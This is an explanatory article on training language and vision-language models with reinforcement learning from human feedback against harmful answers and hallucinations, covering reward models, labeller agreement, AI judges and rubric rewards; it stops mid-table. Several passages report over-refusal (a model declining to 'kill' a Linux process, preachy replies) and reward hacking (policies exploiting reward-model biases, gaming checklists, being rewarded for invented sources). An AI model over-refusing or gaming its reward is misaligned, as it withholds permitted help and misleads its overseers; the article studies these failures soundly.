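# Online reinforcement learning from human feedback against harmful responses and hallucinations in language and vision-language models

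## What RLHF is, and what "online", "harmful" and "hallucination" mean here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the second model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and other developers have also used the method. Part of the purpose was to make chat models less likely to help with dangerous requests and less likely to state falsehoods. RLHF suits the first goal better than the second, because people reading an answer can more easily tell whether it is harmful than whether it is true.

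### Policies, demonstrations and comparisons

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying those probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and y_k is the answer's k-th token. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 comes up 18% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. In RLHF, the policy is the model being trained.

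Before RLHF, developers pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model contains a lot of information but answers badly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences.

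The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers. This works well enough that nearly everyone still starts with it, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes several limits. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. And once the model is writing on its own, it can produce text unlike anything in the demonstrations.

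Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer that reinforcement learning could then maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula for such a task will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula but isn't what anyone wanted. People can, however, recognise a good result that they could neither specify nor produce themselves.

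That leaves the form of the judgement. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for a number, while tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. So the standard unit of feedback is the comparison, a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. (An AI model can supply comparisons as well, and these days often does.)

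People can't supply enough comparisons to train a policy directly. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, supplies the rest of the feedback. It learns from people's comparisons to give any answer a score that predicts which answer they would prefer.

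A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to produce answers that it scores too highly. The score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. To slow this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's.

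### A short history

RLHF in its modern form began with games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long. Most of the tasks they tried needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues later applied the method to language with GPT-2, and a year after that Stiennon and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. Labellers preferred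 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF at Anthropic to open-ended dialogue, with separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, where RLHF dominates, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Training for factual accuracy can likewise replace the reward model with a verifier reward, a score from an automatic check of an answer's claims against evidence. Less of the feedback now comes from humans, too. According to Lambert, academic studies find AI-generated comparisons about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still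 treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

### Two meanings of "online"

In offline training, developers collect a fixed set of comparisons beforehand and train on it without gathering more. Public collections make this easier. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists one with 385,000 human preferences on 18 subjects. A popular offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

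The weakness is that the policy changes during training while the data stays fixed. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, cite a figure from Bai and colleagues that shows how large the change can be. During training, the average ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's passed e^25, or about 72 billion. Comparisons of the starting model's answers may be of little use for training a policy that has changed that much.

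"Online" training is meant to deal with this, but people use the word in two ways. Suppose a starting model answers "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" in two or three sentences. People comparing its answers tend to pick the three-sentence ones, which have room for an extra tip, so the reward model learns that longer is better. During training, the policy drifts towards eight-paragraph answers.

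The developers could respond with on-policy sampling, which means training on answers that the current policy writes. The reward model then scores the eight-paragraph answers too. But it was trained only on short answers, and it scores the long ones highly, so the drift continues.

The developers could instead run a fresh-label round. People read the eight-paragraph answers, and most prefer something shorter. The developers then retrain the reward model with these judgements included and train a new policy against it, so the extra length no longer raises the reward.

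Many systems called "online" have only on-policy sampling. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the word for training on samples from the current policy, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) uses it for preference training on data refreshed from that policy. Neither definition requires a person to look at the new answers. In the online experiment in *CroCo* (2026), the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt and an existing reward model scored them. The policy's performance barely changed from the baseline, while offline training on scores from the same reward model improved it. The paper's explanation is that the online policy was exploiting the reward model's biases, much as in the jumper example. This single experiment is enough to show that training on new answers without new human judgements doesn't guarantee a better model.

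*BPO* (2024) defines training as online if the data includes answers from intermediate versions of the policy, and as on-policy only if the answers consistently come from the same distribution as the policy being trained.

Older papers use these terms in more confusing ways. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" only when people kept labelling new answers during training, and they refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit. What they called "offline" used a fixed reward model, but the policy still learned from its own samples, so many authors today would call it online. Stiennon and colleagues later said they had moved entirely to "the offline setting", by which they meant alternating between collecting large batches of new human labels and retraining, which amounts to fresh-label rounds.

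Bai and colleagues called their procedure "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had people compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and then new policies. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional, because they retrained a new model each round instead of training one model continuously.

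Some cases fall in between. Dong and colleagues define online iterative RLHF as rounds in which the current policies write pairs of answers and a stand-in for a human rater judges each pair. This resembles a fresh-label round, but to save money, their own experiments used a judge model they had trained on public comparisons, so no person saw the new answers. InstructGPT also falls in between. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the labelling and training steps could repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons were between answers from models with only supervised fine-tuning. When a paper reports that "online RLHF" improved a model, it is therefore useful to check who or what judged the new answers.

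### Harmful responses and false refusals

A harmful response is one that, under a stated set of rules, helps someone do harm or is itself abusive, dangerous or discriminatory. The rules matter because there is no agreed list of harms. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. Bai and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined. They asked crowdworkers to provoke bad answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery or toxic language, and to judge for themselves which of two answers was more harmful. One crowdworker might consider a racist line of dialogue for a novel's villain harmful, while another might not. Two published rates of harmful responses can therefore differ only because the teams defined harm differently.

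The opposite fault is the false refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it looks unsafe. In Lambert's example from the chat models of 2023, a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, the usual term for stopping it, and the model replies that it cannot advise on harming Linux processes "or any other living being". The balance between caution and usefulness depends on the developers' guidelines for the training data, and also on the standing instructions that a company gives its deployed model, so Lambert doesn't blame RLHF as such. Any count of harmful responses needs a count of false refusals beside it, because a model that refuses every request gives no harmful responses.

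### Hallucinations

A hallucination is content stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source text, the image or the world. Checking a claim against each of these requires a different method.

When a model works from a source, as in summarising an article or answering questions about a document, it can hallucinate by contradicting the source or adding to it. For example, a summary might report three deaths in a fire where the article reports two injuries. It might also name a street that the article doesn't mention, which is a hallucination relative to the article even if the street is correct. Ouyang and colleagues counted any information in the output that was absent from the input as made up.

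When a model has no source to work from, its answer is judged against real-world facts. Bai and colleagues reproduce a test question about how American presidential elections work, with a fluent answer that puts the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250 or more. The real numbers are 538 and 270. In the better answer, the assistant said that it did not know and suggested a web search.

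Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, add a third case. A VLM may describe an object that isn't in the picture, such as a dog in an empty kitchen, or get an attribute wrong, such as calling a red car blue. It can also make the same kinds of mistake as a text-only model, such as identifying a cathedral correctly from a picture but inventing the year it was completed.

### What a labeller can see

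For RLHF, the practical difference between harm and hallucination is how much work it takes a labeller to compare responses. A labeller can usually tell at once what is wrong with a plan for robbing a bank or a string of insults, but to judge a claim that there are 270 electors, they have to know the real number or look it up. Summaries and image descriptions fall in between, because the labeller has the source text or image on the screen but still has to check the response against it.

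Labellers under time pressure often don't check whether an answer is true. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though a dead link is easy to catch. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seem to have checked summaries for accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the article, which is quick, and the trained models copied whole sentences.

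Errors that the labellers miss carry over to the reward model. In the election example, Bai and colleagues' reward models scored the wrong answer far above the honest abstention. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was partly because a person had written the wrong answer, while the reward models had learnt only from text written by models. Even so, they did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest, and hoped for techniques that don't depend on human judgement. Harmful responses and hallucinations can also overlap. A wrong drug dose in a confident medical answer is both, and a labeller without medical training will miss both the error and the danger.

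Developers first collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The policy then repeatedly generates answers, receives scores and updates, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Developers can stop there or run another round with fresh labels on the new policy's answers. Either way, they still have to check whether the answers improved along with the scores.

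## Collecting human comparisons and training the reward model

A reward model learns only from human comparisons, so most of the decisions at this stage are about who the annotators are, which prompts and answers they see, and what they should count as better.

### Prompts and answers

Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers write some prompts at first, because people rarely sent instructions to GPT-3. Once an early InstructGPT model was running in OpenAI's web interface, its users supplied 26,584 of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user, removed personal details, and split the data by user so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set.

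Ordinary prompts give a model few chances to do harm. In this set, nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, and only 6.9% touched on sensitive content. To reduce harmful responses, developers therefore add adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke bad answers. This practice is called red-teaming. Bai and colleagues invited crowdworkers to try it and collected about 44,000 comparisons. Meta was more systematic with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, giving annotators a list of risks, such as theft, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and a list of styles of attack, such as false premises, misspellings and role play. An annotator might then combine theft with role play by asking for help with a burglary as part of a game.

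Each prompt needs at least two answers that differ enough to be worth comparing. Meta generated two answers with different versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues had a model write several answers, usually 16, and used an early reward model to pick the best. Their crowdworkers then compared better answers than the model would normally give.

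Most projects choose which answers to compare largely at random. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found this inefficient when the budget allows only a few labels. Methods that chose each new pair based on earlier judgements learnt people's preferences better.

### Pairs, rankings and degrees of preference

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. This produces many comparisons from one reading of the prompt, but they all reflect one person's view of the same answers.

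When the team shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, each of the nine answers could appear in eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. The team solved this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update. This also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

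Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers because it wanted as many different prompts as possible, and it gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Bai and colleagues recorded the strength of each preference too, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

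### What counts as better

Labellers need instructions for choosing between a more helpful answer and a safer or more accurate one. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learnt different priorities from those used to produce the published results.

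Even the evaluation instructions let a labeller favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loans. The team also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to guess what someone would do with the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

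Another way to handle the conflict is to collect judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Bai and colleagues did this and found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually also the most harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds of data could learn to judge both qualities. Meta went further by using separate instructions and training two separate reward models, so it needed a rule for combining their scores.

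Bai and colleagues asked red-teamers to pick the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. This let crowdworkers find out how harmful a model's replies could get, but it produced poor training data, because nearly every comparison after the first exchange came from a conversation that had already turned harmful. The models could learn from this data what to avoid, but it contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

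A policy trained on such data can score well by refusing every request that looks risky. Early in the project, many of the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. They advised other developers to have people pick the better answer.

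In early trials, some crowdworkers who had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply got confused and made mistakes. Clear guidelines may help. Meta's annotators wrote an adversarial prompt and then picked the safest answer according to written rules, and Meta excluded any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the other was safe. Even so, only 18% of its safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

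Instructions can also change how safe a finished model appears. For *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up paper from 2022, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, a model with harmlessness training beat a model trained only to be helpful by a much smaller margin on harmlessness than before. The researchers suspected that the new instructions had led crowdworkers to rate the first model lower for its evasive replies.

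### Labellers and how far they agree

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a loose pass mark of 75%, and had to write good replies to delicate prompts. Bai and colleagues did not screen their crowdworkers this way. They spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. At one point about 20 of them were producing roughly 80% of the data, so their tastes strongly influenced the reward model.

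On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures don't show that one project had better labellers, because the tasks differed and the first figure compares researchers with crowdworkers. It is also unclear whether screening helped, since a second group hired by Ouyang and colleagues, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

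Experts also disagree with one another, so disagreement between raters isn't only a result of haste or lack of expertise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to made-up mental health prompts. All three used the same instructions and rated eight aspects of each answer. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40.

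The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general disagree, and they gave scores, which are harder to keep consistent than comparisons. But if raters disagree on principle, hiring more of them won't produce a single right answer.

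### From comparisons to scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. That number is the answer's score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person will prefer A:

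$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. For each comparison, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Say answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other by a larger step.

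| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 people judge this pair and 73 of them choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. So the gap comes to reflect how divided people are, even though each label is only a choice of A or B. Bai and colleagues checked this on new comparisons and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the split very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

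The reward model's prediction of which answer a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

The formula also cannot represent a split among raters. Suppose half of a group of psychiatrists want a firm instruction to call a crisis line, and the other half want a gentler reply that keeps the person talking. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0, the same as for two answers that everyone finds equally good. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large sets of comparisons, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences also tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

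Meta used its four-point scale to add a margin, m, to the loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

In the milder of the two versions it tried, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. With a margin of 1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without a margin, and the gap has to reach 2 for the loss to fall to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart.

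The margin raised the helpfulness reward model's overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%, mostly by improving accuracy on clear-cut pairs. It also pushed scores towards the two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

Adding a loss that separates safe answers from unsafe ones helped the safety reward model more. At a fixed cut-off, the share of unsafe answers it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, though its accuracy on comparisons rose by less than one point. Training on comparisons alone had taught it to pick the safer of two answers better than to judge whether either was safe enough.

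### How accurate reward models are

Accuracy here means the share of new comparisons in which the reward model scores the labeller's chosen answer higher. Meta broke it down by how much better the labeller judged the chosen answer to be.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
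| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Both reward models did little better than chance on pairs of answers that were close in quality. Meta argued that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving a chat model. That is reasonable when the task is to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. It is less reassuring once a policy has learnt to avoid obvious failures, because most of its answers to a prompt will then be close in quality, and the reward model's accuracy tends to fall from one round of training to the next.

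Disagreement among labellers limits the accuracy any reward model can reach, so 64% is closer to the best possible result than it sounds. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose they judged independently, were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Even a perfect reward model would then match a labeller's choice only about 73% of the time. If instead 84% of labellers preferred the same response in every pair, their rate of agreement would be about the same, but the ceiling would be 84%. The actual ceiling is probably between these two figures.

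Ouyang and colleagues' reward models scored 72.4%, not far below that range. To test whether the models had learnt only the habits of particular people, the team split its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy on the unfamiliar group was 69.6%, so most of what the models had learnt carried over. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the models would be for people who would have failed it or never applied.

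### The blind spot for facts

High agreement and an accurate reward model don't guarantee true answers, because labellers can share a mistake. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have rewarded dead links without clicking on them, and a reward model can't learn from such comparisons that a link has to work.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct a bias in labellers' preferences. Suppose 73 out of 100 labellers prefer a confident answer with an invented source to an honest "I don't know". The reward model will learn to score the confident answer about 1 higher. Ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise, and training would then push the policy towards inventing sources.

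Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model scored the better answer higher in 86% of them, while people averaged 75%. In three comparisons, however, the model confidently preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding explanation containing misleading information to the better answer, which was an admission of ignorance.

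The question about American presidential elections produced the worst error. The wrong answer begins by mentioning a Google search and cites usa.gov, so it looks as if someone had checked it. A person wrote the answer, so the example may exaggerate the problem, but the reward model could not check the source.

Meta initialised each reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model so that both would have the same information. Otherwise, the chat model might use information that the reward model lacked, and the reward model could end up scoring hallucinations too highly. Sharing information helps only if labellers prefer accurate responses. If they keep choosing a false claim, the reward model will learn to score it highly, even if it has the information needed to detect the error.

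### Comparisons from AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and red-teaming is unpleasant work. An AI judge is a language model that compares replies in place of people. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used an AI judge only for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, such as instructions to choose the less harmful reply, and called the list a constitution.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained a new model on the rewritten versions. The new model then wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate language model read the prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random, and picked answer (A) or (B). This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture.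 The rest of the training was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

An AI judge can also give a probability for each response, and the reward model can train on these probabilities as soft labels. If the judge gives (A) 60% and (B) 40%, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.41. A hard label, which records the same judgement as a plain win for A, would keep pushing the gap wider. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the policies learnt to give more extreme responses.

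Crowdworkers rated the models trained on AI labels as more harmless than those trained on human labels for harmlessness. But policies trained on the AI labels for too long became preachy and ended many replies to hostile prompts with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each. On summaries, people preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained with human labels 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In dialogue that tested for harm, people rated 88% of the answers harmless with AI labels, 76% with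 human labels and 64% with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The harmlessness result is probably weaker evidence against human judgement than it looks, because the human labels came from the Anthropic project in which red-teamers had picked the more harmful answer. Better-designed human labels might have closed some of the gap. On the other two tasks, human and AI labels performed about equally well. Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help, though Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might.

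Lee and colleagues' AI judges, especially the smaller ones, were sometimes swayed by the order of the answers, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up a common view that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. Collecting more labels tends to average out random errors, but not a bias that all the labels share. The same paper describes work from 2024 in which AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, so the researchers proposed mixing human and AI labels.

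However, calling human labellers "low-bias" is too generous. The crowdworkers who preferred dead links shared a bias, and the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Neither kind of judge can check facts reliably without a source.

People and AI judges can also divide the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a language model to label pairs, with people curating its output, and compared the results with labels that people had made earlier. The two sets of labels matched on 87% of the uncontroversial pairs and 77% of the subjective ones.

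Anthropic called its method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, but the boundary with RLHF isn't sharp. Even in ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores nearly all the answers. Anthropic's reward model had also learnt about helpfulness from people, and some of its AI judges had been trained with RLHF. RLAIF is the better name when no person has compared any of the answers. For a mixture like Anthropic's, it is more informative to say that people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness by rules that people had written.

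### Written rubrics as rewards

A recent alternative does without comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of written criteria for judging an answer, which may be specific to a single prompt. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested,

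$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if answer y meets criterion j for prompt x and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9.

For example, a question about chest pain might have one criterion of each kind. An answer tells the user to call an ambulance (essential), explains what the doctors will do (optional) and avoids recommending an unsafe drug (pitfall), but doesn't ask about other symptoms (important). It earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. If it did recommend the drug, the reward would fall to 0.45.

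A score like this is also easier to inspect than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference can be derived from two rubric scores but doesn't show which criteria either answer met.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical conversations and tested it on others from HealthBench, a benchmark that doctors wrote. The results depended on what the AI judge had in front of it:

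| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, without adding up weights. The experiment didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it doesn't show that rubrics are better than one. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics.

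Still, the table suggests a way around the blind spot for facts. If a rubric for the election question includes "says that there are 538 electors", the judge only has to look for the number. The rubric's writer has to get the fact right once, and labellers don't have to look it up for every new answer. An AI that writes rubrics without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, which may be wrong.

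Policies can also exploit rubrics. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), some models learnt to write an overview of the answer they were supposed to give, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist. The researchers wanted each requirement to be objective and to cover a single point, partly because rewarding an answer for something it hasn't done often harms training more than missing a reward it deserves. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls such undeserved points vacuous credit. It tests for them by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards the point.

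A rubric can also omit criteria or go out of date as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by comparing pairs of answers during training and turning the differences into new criteria. The method scored up to 8 percentage points higher than training on human-written rubrics alone. But changing rubrics along with the policy can create what Shan and Shao describe as a feedback loop, in which the criteria drift away from what people originally wanted while the scores continue to improve.

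## The sample, score and update loop

Once developers have a reward model, training can run without people rating answers. In each step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from each score. An update then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The next step begins with new answers from the updated policy. Nobody has to label the prompts, so they are cheap to collect. For this stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts that its customers had submitted.

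### From prompt to penalised score

The policy picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one try and a false one on the next. Training depends on this variation because it compares answers that the policy already gives some of the time.

Developers usually cap the length of answers to save computing time. An answer cut off mid-sentence is unlike the reward model's training data, so its score is unpredictable. Lambert recommends scoring only the answers that finish and penalizing the others for running too long.

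For Llama 2, Meta combined the outputs of two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, into one score. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Helpfulness therefore couldn't offset a safety score below the cut-off. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, so the tags were needed too. Meta then rescaled the combined scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

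The KL penalty for an answer y to a prompt x is

$$\eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and η sets the strength of the penalty (many papers write β). Suppose the policy writes a 200-token answer and gives every token a probability 2% higher than the reference model does. The whole answer is then about 52 times as probable as before, and the logarithm of 52 is about 4. With η = 0.1, the answer loses 0.4 from its score. Small changes to single tokens add up, which is why developers can use a small η and still restrain the policy. An answer that has become less probable than it was under the reference model gets a bonus instead.

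### The objective and its ideal solution

Over many prompts and answers, the loop tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. The divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

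Without the penalty in the second term, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy which only maximised a safety reward would tend to avoid answering. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately.

The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/η), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

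$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is that total. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability with η = 1 | Probability with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and partly false | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
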